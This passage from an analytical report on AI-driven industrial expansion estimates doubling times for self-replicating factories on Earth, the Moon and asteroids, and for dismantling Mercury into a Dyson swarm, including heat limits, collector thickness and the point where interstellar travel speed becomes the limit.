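Binder expects mining and smelting to keep pace with energy, but leaves open whether chips, robots and vehicles will too, as they have long supply chains and need advanced manufacturing. Delays alone could greatly lengthen the doubling time. By the lag equation, an industry that could grow at a rate of 20 per year without delays would double every seven weeks with a three-month lag and every ten weeks with a six-month lag.

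Rockets may be slow to build, since aircraft, the closest comparison in Binder's data, take 9 to 12 months to assemble. A company that builds many rockets at once can still grow quickly, but if a space industry had to wait for new rockets from Earth before each round of expansion, every doubling would take longer.

### Biological comparisons and the physical floor

Forethought uses animals to estimate how short the doubling time could eventually become. Fruit flies reach adulthood in seven days and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so in ideal conditions two flies could become 202 in eight days, doubling every 1.2 days. Rat populations can double in about six weeks. Forethought takes this as evidence that organisms complex enough to have brains can copy themselves in days or weeks, and that advanced machines might too.

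Epoch AI accepts that the comparison proves fast doubling is physically possible, but objects that people can keep swapping one comparison for another. The choice matters because the fourth-root trend gives about a week for a one-milligram animal and almost three years for one of 600 kg. Flies and rats also eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, whereas factories start with ore. Some algae need only sunlight and simple chemicals and still double every couple of hours, but Binder points out that they can't generate electricity or form large, stable structures. Biology is therefore poor evidence about how fast an industry that makes steel and chips could grow.

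Epoch AI proposes engineering studies instead, but could think of only one public example, Binder's solar design. That design is much better evidence than fruit flies because other engineers can check the mass and energy of each part, though it covers only one industry.

The same approach gives a rough physical lower limit on the doubling time. Chemistry sets a minimum energy for turning raw materials into a product, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice that minimum. If every material in Binder's design took only the minimum, the system with storage and 1,000 km of transmission would generate the energy needed to make it in 3.4 days. Panels that powered machines beside them, without storage, would take about ten hours. Neither figure includes the factories. Nanotechnology that sent power over long distances would need similar cables and batteries, so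 Binder expects its energy supply to take weeks to double. Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days if it used all its power locally. Doubling in less than a second, as in Forethought's most aggressive extrapolation, is impossible for anything that runs on ordinary sunlight.

The next table combines learning with a floor. The doubling time starts at one year, falls until it reaches the floor, and stays there for the rest of the 55.5 doublings.

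| Shortest doubling time | Growth rate doubles every doubling | Every three doublings | Every five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28 years | 28 years | 29 years |
| 1 month | 5.7 years | 7.7 years | 9.7 years |
| 16 days | 3.6 years | 6.0 years | 8.3 years |

If the doubling time can't fall below six months, the speed of learning changes the total time by less than a year. It matters much more if industry can eventually double in weeks, because the slow early doublings then take up most of the total time.

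Earth has room for only a few of these doublings. Covering all its land with Binder's panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which is 8.4 doublings from what the world uses now. At 16 days each, those doublings would take about four and a half months. The other 47 would have to happen away from Earth, where the first factories would have no existing industry to supply them.

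## Self-expanding factories on the Moon and asteroids

The first factory on the Moon or an asteroid would have no suppliers nearby, so anything it couldn't make would have to come from Earth. A forecast of its growth needs a seed mass (the mass of the first set of equipment sent), a closure (the share of a factory's own mass that it can make from local materials) and a local doubling time.

Seed mass, like any baseline, matters little in a long forecast. A factory that starts at 100 tonnes needs 60.5 doublings to reach half the mass of Mercury, and one that starts at 1,000 tonnes needs 57.2. Low closure matters more because it can stop the doublings.

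### How imports limit growth

If closure is c, every tonne of new equipment contains 1 − c tonnes of imports. Yearly imports of M tonnes therefore allow at most

new equipment per year = M / (1 − c)

Launching 100 tonnes of imports supports 1,000 tonnes of new equipment at 90% closure and 10,000 tonnes at 99%.

In the model, M depends on today's launch capacity. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) assumes that landing one tonne near the Moon's poles takes four tonnes in low Earth orbit. If every rocket in 2025 had carried cargo for the Moon, the 3,194 tonnes launched to orbit that year would have put about 800 tonnes on the surface. The table shows what that would support if the machines could otherwise double every year.

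| Closure | Most new equipment per year | Largest factory that can still double yearly | Doublings from a 100-tonne seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,000 tonnes | 5,800 tonnes | 5.9 |
| 90% | 8,000 tonnes | 11,500 tonnes | 6.9 |
| 95% | 16,000 tonnes | 23,000 tonnes | 7.9 |
| 99% | 80,000 tonnes | 115,000 tonnes | 10.2 |
| 99.9% | 800,000 tonnes | 1.2 million tonnes | 13.5 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

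Once the factory reaches the size in the third column, its growth becomes linear. Either cutting the imported share by a factor of ten or launching ten times as much allows another 3.3 doublings before then.

If launches also double every 2.5 years, as they did between 2019 and 2025, and closure stays at 99%, the lunar industry will eventually double every 2.5 years as well, even if its machines could copy themselves in one year. Closure determines how large the industry can be for a given amount of imports, but as long as the industry needs any imports, it can't grow faster than launches in the long run. At full closure, launch capacity no longer limits growth in the model.

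Launch capacity hardly limits the seed itself. Landing 100 tonnes would require launching about 400 tonnes to low orbit, an eighth of what rockets carried in 2025. That would cost about $1.5 billion at Terzi and Nicoli's average launch cost.

Closure can depend heavily on a single product. L5 News' *Off Planet Industry* lists the inputs for a proposed space factory that would make 100,000 tonnes of products a year, mostly from lunar material. The factory would need 4,900 tonnes from Earth, including 3,500 tonnes of parts for klystrons, the tubes that generate microwaves. If it made those parts itself, the same tonnage of imports could support 3.5 times the output.

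### Where four designs got their doubling times

The best-known design is the lunar factory in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study. Robots would strip-mine lunar soil around a circular factory, which would extract the useful elements, shape them into parts and build outwards under a roof of solar cells. Freitas and Zachary (1981) explain that the team chose the seed mass of 100 tonnes, roughly what four Apollo missions could land. At that mass, some of the chemical plants were already close to their smallest practical size.

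The team also chose one year as a "trial replication time", then estimated the machinery needed to make 100 tonnes of parts a year. The total mass was consistent with a 100-tonne seed, but this is a weak check because the estimated power demand ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts.

Even with the replication time fixed at one year, the forecast depends on how the machines cooperate. If each factory spends a year building its own copy, and the seed takes a year to set up, output reaches about 51,000 tonnes a year after ten years. If all the machines work together on each new copy, its parts start working sooner and the doubling time approaches 8.3 months. Freitas and Zachary calculate that output would then reach about a million tonnes a year after ten years.

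*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas 1980) describes a spacecraft that would land a 443-tonne seed on a moon of a giant planet in another star system. Over 500 years, the seed would grow into a 346,000-tonne factory, which would spend another 500 years building and fuelling a new probe.

The factory's mass doubles every 52 years, since growing from 443 to 346,000 tonnes in 500 years takes 9.6 doublings. At that rate, the 55.5 doublings from today's launches to a Dyson swarm would take about 2,900 years. They would take almost 28,000 years if the doubling time were 500 years, as the building period is sometimes misread to mean. Freitas chose the length of the building period as part of the mission and then solved for the growth rate and the size of the factory, so the result doesn't show the fastest such a factory could grow.

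Metzger and colleagues come closest to calculating a growth rate. In their spreadsheet model, 7.7 tonnes of excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and robots land on the Moon, and workers on Earth operate the robots. This equipment can't copy itself but builds a cruder second generation, which is 2.5 times as heavy because the local alloys are poor. Later generations become more capable until the sixth needs nothing from Earth.

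Metzger and colleagues assume that each generation lasts two years, but the equipment can multiply several times over in one generation, so two years is not the doubling time. Working at full speed, the industry grows to 40,000 tonnes of equipment after importing 41 tonnes in total. If it works at half speed until it no longer needs imports, it takes only 12 tonnes from Earth but ends with 156 tonnes of equipment. Metzger and colleagues then extrapolate at the fastest growth their model allows, in which each set of machines makes two more in a year. Equipment therefore triples every year, a doubling time of 7.6 months.

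The result depends heavily on how fast the printers work. The model assumes 0.5 kg an hour, while commercial machines at the time printed 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At those speeds, each generation would need up to ten years to build the next. Metzger and colleagues reply that the printers could make moulds instead, and that casting parts in these should easily reach 1 kg an hour. Their answer is good for simple metal parts but not for motors or circuits.

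Sunlight matters almost as much. Reducing the share of time that solar power is available from 70% to 40% cuts the final size of the industry more than tenfold, because each generation has only four-sevenths as many working hours and the loss compounds. If every later doubling also took 1.75 times as long, a long forecast would shrink by far more than tenfold.

*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* proposes a factory that astronauts would run on Mercury, Mars or an asteroid, or that workers on Earth would operate remotely on the Moon. It doesn't calculate a doubling time, and states only that a factory that doubled in under a year could become a large colony within two decades, after a setup period of about ten years. It also gives no seed mass, but projects several million tonnes of equipment after 10 to 12 doublings, which implies a seed of very roughly 1,000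 to 5,000 tonnes.

The paper gives production rates for individual machines. A machine that makes steel pipe produces its own mass in two days, and one that makes nuts takes 10 to 26 days. Passing metal through about five machines and robotic assemblers would take 12 to 20 days by this measure. These figures leave out mining, smelting, power stations and the complicated parts that would come from Earth, so the whole factory would double much more slowly.

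| Design | Seed mass | Closure | Doubling time | Basis of the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory, 1980 study | 100 tonnes | 80% or more | 8 to 12 months | The designers' choice, with a rough check |
| Interstellar probe, 1980 | 443 tonnes | 100% | 52 years | A chosen building period of 500 years |
| Lunar bootstrapping model | 7.7 tonnes at first, 12 to 41 in total | Rises to 100% | 7.6 months at best | A calculation from assumed masses and printing speeds |
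| Guided factory, 2021 | No figure | No figure | "Under one year" | A hypothetical example |

The closure of the 1980 lunar factory, meaning the share of a copy's mass that it could produce without imports from Earth, is uncertain. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, puts it at 80%, so a 100-tonne copy would need 20 tonnes from Earth. Freitas and Zachary cite 90 to 96%, but those figures come from studies of space factories that didn't copy themselves.

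Some plans from the same period were even more optimistic. In one from the *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review*, a lunar installation increases the material it sends into space from 4,700 to 300,000 tonnes a year in less than two years. That is six doublings, averaging under four months each, even though the installation would work only during the lunar day.

None of these numbers is better evidence than Binder's estimate of about a year for industry on Earth, which at least starts from records of real factories. A forecaster who uses one year for the Moon is mostly assuming that the advantages of space, such as free land and nearly constant sunlight in some places, cancel out the lack of suppliers.

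### Electronics and bearings

A space factory would keep importing some parts, which designers call "vitamins". Freitas and Zachary list microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

Electronics account for about 390 kg of the first 7.7 tonnes in Metzger and colleagues' model, or 5%, so a lunar industry that made everything except electronics would have 95% closure. In the model, the industry makes 90% of its electronics in the third generation, 95% in the fourth and 99% in the fifth. If electronics stay at 5% of the mass, overall closure would rise to 99.5%, 99.75% and 99.95% in those generations. With 800 tonnes of imports a year, the limit on new equipment would rise from 16,000 tonnes a year at 95% closure to 1.6 million at 99.95%.

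The last step is the hardest because it requires making computer chips. Metzger and colleagues find that if chips were imported, their mass would grow exponentially with the industry, and launching them would become too expensive within a few decades. They expect robots to build basic lithography machines on the Moon by the fifth generation. This seems the weakest part of their schedule, since only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines on Earth, although they assume that early lunar chips would have fewer transistors than chips made on Earth.

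Freitas's figures suggest that electronics could also lengthen the local doubling time. A robot shaping ordinary parts would make its own mass in about a week, whereas one making electronics would take about 32 years. If electronics were 5% of a factory's mass, even a factory consisting entirely of electronics-making robots would need 1.6 years to make the electronics for one copy. These rates come from chip-making in the 1970s and assume that a one-tonne robot replaces each worker, so they are a poor guide to modern equipment. But they show that parts that make up little of a factory's mass can require much of its machinery.

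*Self replicating probes in SETI* is more optimistic. It claims that machines could 3D-print neural network circuits from much the same materials as their other parts. This would avoid the need for a chip industry, but printed circuits would probably be larger and slower than chips, so each robot might have to carry more of them.

Bearings are a smaller problem. Nearly every motor and wheel needs them, and they have to be hard and very accurately shaped, but they weigh so little that a factory could import them. It could also use simpler joints that wear out sooner. Either choice would work for about the first ten doublings, after which the factory would be large enough to justify a specialised bearing plant.

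Adding machines to make the missing parts can create new gaps, because those machines contain parts of their own. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires 0.5 new kinds on average. The list of parts grows to 2,000 kinds and then stops. If each kind requires 0.9 new kinds, the list grows to 10,000, and if each requires one or more, it never ends. Industry on Earth makes all its own parts, so the list must end somewhere, but Freitas and Zachary say nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

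### Scarce elements

Lunar soil contains plenty of silicon, aluminium, iron and oxygen, but very little of many other elements. Freitas and Zachary measured the problem with an extraction ratio, the mass of soil that a factory has to process for each tonne of product. For one element it is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the factory manages to extract. If the factory extracts all the elements from the same soil, the one with the highest R determines how much it has to dig.

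| Product | Number of elements | Soil needed for full closure, per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of materials used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 tonnes |
| A simpler mix based on US consumption | 28 | 1,631 tonnes |
| The lunar factory | 18 | 45 tonnes |

In all three cases the factory reaches 90% closure with only 2 to 14 tonnes of soil, so nearly all the digging is for the last 10%. Freitas and Zachary conclude that importing the last 5 to 10% may well be cheaper. That makes sense for a factory of fixed size or for the first few doublings, but under the import rule a factory can't grow indefinitely that way.

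A single scarce element can account for most of the rock a factory has to process. The factory for Freitas's probe would process 3,860 kg of rock a second, about two-thirds of it to obtain the large amounts of molybdenum the probe's engines need. Freitas estimates that redesigning the probe around common elements could cut its mass or building time at least tenfold.

The Moon also has little hydrogen, carbon or nitrogen outside the ice at its poles. According to *Guided Self Replicating Factory*, that ice holds 48 to 73 million tonnes of easily accessible hydrogen. If hydrogen made up 1% of new equipment, 48 million tonnes would be enough for 4.8 billion tonnes of equipment, or 25.5 doublings from a 100-tonne seed. Using some of the hydrogen as rocket fuel would reduce the number of doublings. Metzger and colleagues therefore want to move the industry to the asteroid belt early. The belt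 contains about 3 × 10^18 tonnes of material, enough for another 29 doublings.

### What AI labour would change

AI could remove the need to import people. In the guided factory, each doubling of the equipment requires almost twice as many astronauts, so 10 to 12 doublings would require tens of thousands. They would need food, housing and transport from Earth, so the number of people would limit growth just as the supply of chips would.

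People on Earth could control the first robots on the Moon, despite a round-trip signal delay of about 2.5 seconds. But the number of operators would have to grow with the number of robots, and remote control would be impractical in the asteroid belt. Capable AI would solve both problems. Slow robots also increase the mass that must be launched. In Metzger and colleagues' model, robots that take three times as long to assemble equipment raise the total mass landed from 41 to 83 tonnes, while robots that are three times as fast lower it to about 12.

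AI engineers could also raise closure through better design. *Guided Self Replicating Factory* estimates that designing the system that shapes and assembles parts may take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. A million AI engineers could do that work in months if they could do it in parallel. They could also look for designs that use fewer elements and so require digging much less soil.

AI couldn't increase the amount of molybdenum in lunar soil, and much of the work would have to wait for tests. When Metzger and colleagues built their model, basic oxygen production was the only chemical process it required that NASA had field-tested, and those tests took place on a Hawaiian volcano. The most useful tests for forecasting would measure how many kilograms of finished parts a machine makes per hour for each kilogram of its own mass, and how long it keeps working in lunar dust. AI could analyse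 the results quickly, but testing whether a machine lasts two years would still take two years unless engineers found a reliable way to speed up the wear.

### When full closure has to arrive

The next table shows how much a late chip industry delays growth. A 100-tonne seed with 95% closure doubles every year until imports limit it. Once it reaches full closure, it doubles every year again until the industry has half the mass of Mercury.

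| Year of full closure | 800 tonnes of imports a year | 8,000 tonnes of imports a year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 60.5 years | 60.5 years |
| Year 20 | 69.4 years | 66.5 years |
| Year 30 | 78.6 years | 75.5 years |

If the factory reaches full closure within about eight years, adding to present launch capacity would not bring the end date forward. Beyond year eight, each additional year before closure delays the end date by most of a year, because linear growth adds little compared with doubling. Reaching full closure in year 20 instead of year 30 saves about nine years, while launching ten times as much saves only about three.

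## Taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm

An industry in space that makes all its own equipment still needs rock and energy, and Mercury is a good place to find both. Sunlight there is more than six times as strong as at Earth, and lifting the whole planet into space would take 1.8 × 10^30 joules, the Sun's total output over 79 minutes. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (Carrigan, 2008) cites Dyson's estimate that taking apart and rearranging a planet the size of Jupiter would take 800 years of the Sun's total output.

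Armstrong and Sandberg give the best-known calculation of how long it would take to dismantle Mercury. Their full model is in a March 2013 preprint. A reader who compared the preprint with the article published that year in *Acta Astronautica* says the journal cut the section on launching, which includes Mercury, to one paragraph.

The calculation is an example of exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. Epoch AI considers it a striking one, and notes that this kind of work is better at showing that a technology is possible than at predicting when it will arrive. The model's timeline starts when the first machines are already working on Mercury, so it excludes the years needed to design them.

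### The loop

The plan is a loop with four steps. Machines mine rock on Mercury and launch it into space with mass drivers, which are long electromagnetic tracks. Factories turn the rock into solar collectors. The collectors send power back to Mercury, where it runs more mines and launchers. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

- One-third of the sunlight that hits a collector reaches Mercury as usable power.
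- The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface.
- One-tenth of the power goes into launching rock. The rest goes into processing it or is lost.
- Turning rock into a working collector in the right orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

Spreading half of Mercury over a sphere the size of its orbit gives 3.92 kg per square metre, the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Under these assumptions, machines finish dismantling the planet after 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

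The last rock to leave still needs five years to become working collectors, so the swarm would be complete after about 36 years. Later users of the estimate sometimes miss this delay. For example, *The Undulator Radiation Collider* (2017), a design for a particle accelerator powered by a Dyson swarm, gives 30 years for a complete swarm.

### Why five years is not the doubling time

The five years is the lag between launching rock and getting power from it, though readers often mistake it for the swarm's doubling time. If the swarm doubled every five years, it would need 55.2 doublings, or 276 years, to grow from one square kilometre to the full 4.21 × 10^16.

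The real doubling time depends on how many new collectors each collector pays for.

| Step | For one square metre of collector |
|---|---|
| Sunlight at Mercury's orbit | 9,030 watts |
| Power that reaches Mercury (one-third) | 3,010 watts |
| Power used for launching (one-tenth) | 301 watts |
| Rock launched, at 9 megajoules per kg | 1,055 kg a year |
| Material suitable for collectors (half) | 528 kg a year |
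| New collectors, at 3.92 kg per square metre | 135 square metres a year |

A collector therefore captures enough energy to replace itself in under three days, and enough to build about 670 times its own area during the five-year lag. Putting a = 135 and τ = 5 into the lag equation, λ = a × e^(−λτ), gives a growth rate of 0.98 a year and a doubling time of 0.70 years, or about eight and a half months.

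The total time follows from the same numbers:

years to dismantle Mercury = (ln N + ln(1 + λτ)) / λ − τ

N is the final area divided by the starting area, so ln N is 38.3. The second logarithm allows for the slow start, since the first new collectors start working only after five years. The formula subtracts τ because the last rock leaves Mercury five years before its collectors start working. The answer is (38.3 + 1.8) / 0.98 − 5, or about 36 years.

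When the last rock leaves Mercury, less than 1% of the swarm is working, because the rest is still being processed in factories. The working collectors have doubled about 48 times by then and deliver roughly 10^24 watts. The remaining seven doublings use material already in space.

The 36-year estimate is more than four years longer than the published figure. Armstrong and Sandberg do not give their equations, so the cause is uncertain. Part of the difference may come from the energy needed to lift material off Mercury. The first kilogram takes 9 megajoules, but the average is 5.5 because the planet's gravity weakens as it shrinks. Using the average from the start gives 33 years. The two calculations are close enough to confirm that the doubling time is well under a year.

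A lag equals the doubling time only if each collector supplies enough energy during the lag to build about 1.4 times its own area in new collectors. The source list for a video by the science channel Kurzgesagt treats the two as equal. It multiplies about 60 doublings by a construction time of one month to get five years, then rounds up to a decade. With Armstrong and Sandberg's other assumptions, a one-month lag would mean a doubling every 12 days, and Mercury would be completely dismantled in less than two years.

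### Which assumptions decide the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Doubling time | Years to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 months | 36 |
| Lag of one year | 2.3 months | 10 |
| Lag of six months | 1.3 months | 6 |
| Collectors ten times less efficient | 13 months | 59 |
| Collectors 95% efficient | 7.2 months | 30 |

The lag matters most. Cutting it to a fifth saves 26 years, while making the collectors almost three times as efficient saves only six. Starting with ten square kilometres of panels instead of one saves about two years.

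The 95% figure is close to the physical limit. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculates that a swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun could turn about that share of sunlight into useful work. The limit would be slightly lower at Mercury's orbit, where collectors run hotter, and some more power would be lost in sending it to Mercury.

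There is more room to shorten the lag. In the solar design from the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the average unit of energy goes into materials two or three days before the system starts producing power. That figure leaves out transport and waiting between factories. In space, collectors also have to reach their places around the Sun, and Mercury takes 88 days to orbit it. A lag of six months to a year therefore seems possible for a mature industry, but the first generation of factories would probably be much slower.

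These calculations cover only energy, because Armstrong and Sandberg assume that mines, launchers and factories are available whenever there is enough power to run them. Even the first square kilometre of panels would supply enough power to launch about a million tonnes of rock a year, 330 times the mass that rockets carried to orbit in 2025. The starting equipment would therefore have to include a large mine and a launcher as well as the panels. In *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong (2018) guessed that the world could build the one-square-kilometre seed in about 15 years if everyone wanted to, but gave no calculation.

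By the end, the launchers would have to lift 10^16 kg a second. On a full-sized Mercury, that is 139 kg from every square metre each second, which would lower the surface by about 2.6 centimetres a second. Nobody has designed mining equipment that could work on ground dropping that fast.

Suppose instead that the machinery starts by launching a million tonnes a year and doubles every year, roughly the rate Binder calculates for automated industry on Earth. Lifting all of Mercury would then take 48 years, however much spare power the collectors supplied. To finish in the published 31 years, the mines, launchers and factories would have to copy themselves faster than Binder expects with present methods. Sandberg has said that the main difficulty is planning how many of each machine to build at each moment, rather than energy or heat.

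*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) models a swarm built with scarce launchers. Mass drivers launch the swarm from Mars, and the target is only to match the energy Earth used in 2019. The swarm reaches that target after several decades, and only if builders keep adding mass drivers and spend at least half of the swarm's power on construction. If work began in the late 2030s, the swarm could supply Earth by 2090. The swarm in the Mercury model passes the same level of power after about 11 years. Stronger sunlight helps, but the larger reason is probably that its launchers multiply as fast as its power supply.

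### Sending power back to Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg describe large, lightweight mirrors that focus sunlight on engines or solar cells, which turn it into useful power. Some readers thought the mirrors would shine sunlight directly onto Mercury, and objected that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics.

The objection would be right if the model relied on mirrors alone. Mirrors and lenses cannot make a surface brighter than the light source. Each square metre of Mercury could therefore receive at most as much light as a square metre of the Sun's surface emits, about 63 million watts. Over the whole planet, that is 4.7 × 10^21 watts, about 200 times less than the model requires at the end.

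Sandberg replied that the plan does not rely on mirrors in this way. He recalled that the collectors would turn sunlight into electricity and could send it to Mercury as microwaves, which antennas on the ground would turn back into electricity. This answers the objection, because electricity can heat a small object to any temperature as long as the power station gives off enough waste heat somewhere colder, and the collectors would give theirs off into space. Each conversion loses some energy, but the model already allows for losing two-thirds.

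Receiving the power is harder. At 10^24 watts, receivers covering all of Mercury would have to take in more than 10^10 watts per square metre. The problem is even larger in *The Undulator Radiation Collider*, where a receiver thousands of kilometres across would take in around 10^12 watts per square metre. Receivers that turned even 1% of such a beam into heat would quickly melt.

### The heat limit

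The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* makes this objection for the planet as a whole. Whatever energy machines waste on Mercury turns into heat, and the surface can lose heat to space only by glowing. The power it can radiate is

P = 5.67 × 10^−8 × area × temperature^4

with the area in square metres and the temperature in kelvin. Mercury's area is 7.4 × 10^13 square metres. If all the Sun's power reached the planet and became heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K. At the 10^24 watts that the model delivers near the end, with nine-tenths becoming heat, it would still reach about 21,000 K.

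Most of Mercury's rock and iron melts at around 2,000 K and boils at around 3,000 K. Tantalum hafnium carbide, which has one of the highest known melting points of any compound, melts at about 4,000 K. These temperatures limit how fast the planet can lose heat, and therefore how fast anyone can lift its material into space.

The first column of results follows the post in assuming that each joule used for lifting produces another joule of waste heat. It also treats Mercury's size as fixed. As the planet shrank, its surface area would fall, but each kilogram would become easier to lift. For a planet of even density, these two effects cancel exactly, so machines could keep lifting the same mass each year, and the total time is five-thirds of the simple estimate. The last column also assumes, like Armstrong and Sandberg, that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting, and that all the rest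 becomes heat on Mercury.

| Surface temperature | One joule wasted per joule of lifting | The same, on a shrinking planet | Nine joules wasted, on a shrinking planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,600 years | 23,000 years | 204,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 850 years | 1,400 years | 12,700 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 280 years | 2,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 53 years | 88 years | 800 years |

Making factories copy themselves faster cannot shorten these times. Growth in the recalculated 36-year schedule could not continue as planned after year 26, when the surface reaches 2,000 K and machines have lifted only about one ten-thousandth of the planet.

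The most practical remedy is to waste less energy on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that factories in orbit could process the rock, so that only digging, receiving power and launching would happen on the surface. If those steps wasted one joule for every nine that went into lifting, machines could lift the whole planet in about 160 years at 2,000 K. To lift nearly all of it in four years, as the original schedule requires, they could waste only about 0.3%. That seems unrealistic for equipment that also has to dig up the ground beneath it.

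Storing the heat inside the planet would not help much. Warming all of Mercury by 1,000 K would absorb less than a tenth of the energy needed to lift it, and heat would travel only about 25 metres through rock in ten years.

Another option in the post is to throw rock a few hundred metres up and catch it with heavy satellites that pass low overhead. The collision would waste about half the energy as heat, but the heat would end up in the satellites, which could radiate it away from Mercury. The idea is ingenious, but the satellites would have to survive repeated impacts at orbital speed.

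### Thinner collectors

A better reply is that the swarm doesn't need all of Mercury. The half-millimetre thickness comes from spreading half the planet's mass over the sphere, not from what a mirror requires. Armstrong and Sandberg say the most likely design is a film about 0.001 mm thick, held up by stiffer struts. The film would weigh 1/500 as much as a half-millimetre sheet.

This thickness is reasonable. *Deflective Sunshades* (2026), a design study for large structures to deflect sunlight, takes 0.001 mm as the minimum thickness for aluminium film. Present solar sails use films of 1 to 10 grams per square metre, according to *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026). *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (Pinault, Lacki and colleagues, 2026) puts the lightest possible swarm at 0.8 grams per square metre, which is about the weight at which sunlight pushes an absorbing sheet outwards as hard as the Sun's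 gravity pulls it in.

The table compares the mass of a complete swarm at Mercury's orbit with the mass of the asteroid belt, 2.39 × 10^21 kg.

| Collector | Weight per square metre | Mass of the swarm | Compared with the asteroid belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, 0.5 mm | 3,920 g | 1.65 × 10^23 kg | 69 times |
| Iron film, 0.001 mm | 7.9 g | 3.3 × 10^20 kg | 14% |
| Aluminium film, 0.001 mm | 2.7 g | 1.1 × 10^20 kg | 5% |
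| Lightest possible | 0.8 g | 3.4 × 10^19 kg | 1.4% |

With the iron film, machines would have to lift only one five-hundredth of Mercury. At 2,000 K, with one joule wasted for each joule of lifting, this would cut the minimum time set by waste heat from 1,400 years to about three.

Thin film also speeds up growth, because each tonne of rock makes 500 times as much collector. In the lag model, the time to lift enough material falls from 36 years to about 15, though the heat limit would add about two years near the end. In the 2018 talk, Armstrong gave a similar figure of 15 years or less for a realistic project, but he did not calculate it.

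The saving is smaller if machines are the bottleneck. With machinery that doubles once a year, thin film shortens the project from 48 years to 39. Thin film also removes nine of the 55.5 doublings needed to get from today's launches to half the mass of Mercury.

All these figures count only the film. If struts, cables and engines weighed ten times as much as the film, the three years at the heat limit would become 31. In a design with mirrors and engines, the engines would also need radiators for their waste heat. Garrett explains that the radiator area needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the radiator's temperature. An engine radiating at 1,000 K would need about 0.05 square metres of radiator per square metre of mirror, and one at 600 K would need 0.4. Even at 1,000 K, radiators weighing 1 kg per square metre would add 53 grams to each square metre of mirror, almost seven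 times the weight of the film.

Covering the film with solar cells would avoid this problem, since a flat sheet at Mercury's orbit could radiate its own waste heat at about 480 K. The cells and their wiring would add some weight, but probably much less than engines and radiators would. The film would also wear out. Pinault and colleagues expect collisions and decay in a large swarm to produce debris ranging from large fragments to dust, so the swarm's owners would have to keep replacing collectors. Replacing them would hardly slow construction if the swarm doubled every few months, but it would have to continue for as long as the swarm existed.

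### Asteroids instead of Mercury

If collectors are this light, the asteroid belt contains several times as much material as they need. Sandberg now prefers very light foils that sunlight holds up, and says that a swarm of these could be built from only the biggest asteroids, without taking Mercury apart.

Some astronomers disagree because they assume thicker collectors. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) takes 1 mm as the minimum thickness. A sphere that thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would need about 150 times the mass of the asteroid belt. The belt has only enough material for a sphere less than a quarter of the size of Mercury's orbit, where the collectors would reach 1,000 K. Solar sails already use far thinner films, so 1 mm is too high a minimum for the film itself, though it may not be too high for a complete collector with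 its supports.

Heat also slows the dismantling of small bodies much less. At a given temperature and density, dismantling time grows with the cube of a body's radius, because a larger body has more mass for its surface area and stronger gravity. Machines could therefore dismantle a body one-tenth as wide as Mercury a thousand times faster. Vesta, one of the largest asteroids, has a radius of about 260 km and is less dense than Mercury. If machines wasted one joule as heat for each joule they used to lift material, they could dismantle Vesta in about 11 years at 1,000 K, compared with 23,000 years for Mercury. They could also work on many asteroids at once.

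Sunlight in the asteroid belt is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury's orbit, so a swarm there would need about 50 times as much film to collect the same power. If the film were iron 0.001 mm thick, it would need about seven times the mass of the whole belt. Builders would therefore have to move the film closer to the Sun, perhaps by using it as a solar sail, and the journey would add to the lag. With thin film, increasing the lag from five years to ten would extend the time needed to collect the material from about 15 years to 29. Using asteroids would solve most of the heat problem, but it would save time only if the film could travel inwards quickly.

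## When travel speed replaces factory growth as the limit

A finished Dyson swarm would use most of the Sun's output, so industry would need another star to double again. Growth inside the solar system can be limited by how fast industry copies itself, but travel speed becomes the limit once industry expands to other stars, because it can reach new material and starlight only as fast as its craft can travel.

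### Where the limit changes

Suppose every cubic light year holds the same amount of matter, and industry uses everything within a distance r of the Sun. The amount it uses is proportional to r³. For r³ to grow at a rate λ, r has to grow at λ/3, so the frontier has to move outwards at

frontier speed = λ × r / 3

The required speed rises with distance. If craft can travel no faster than v, they fall behind once the frontier passes

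r = 3v / λ

With a one-year doubling time, λ is 0.693 a year. At half the speed of light, travel speed replaces replication as the limit at a distance of 3 × 0.5 / 0.693 = 2.2 light years. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light years away, so replication would stop being the limit once industry had used up the solar system. The table gives the crossover distance in light years for other cases.

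| Doubling time | 10% of light speed | 50% of light speed | 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 year | 0.4 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 5 years | 2.2 | 11 | 21 |
| 35 years | 15 | 76 | 150 |

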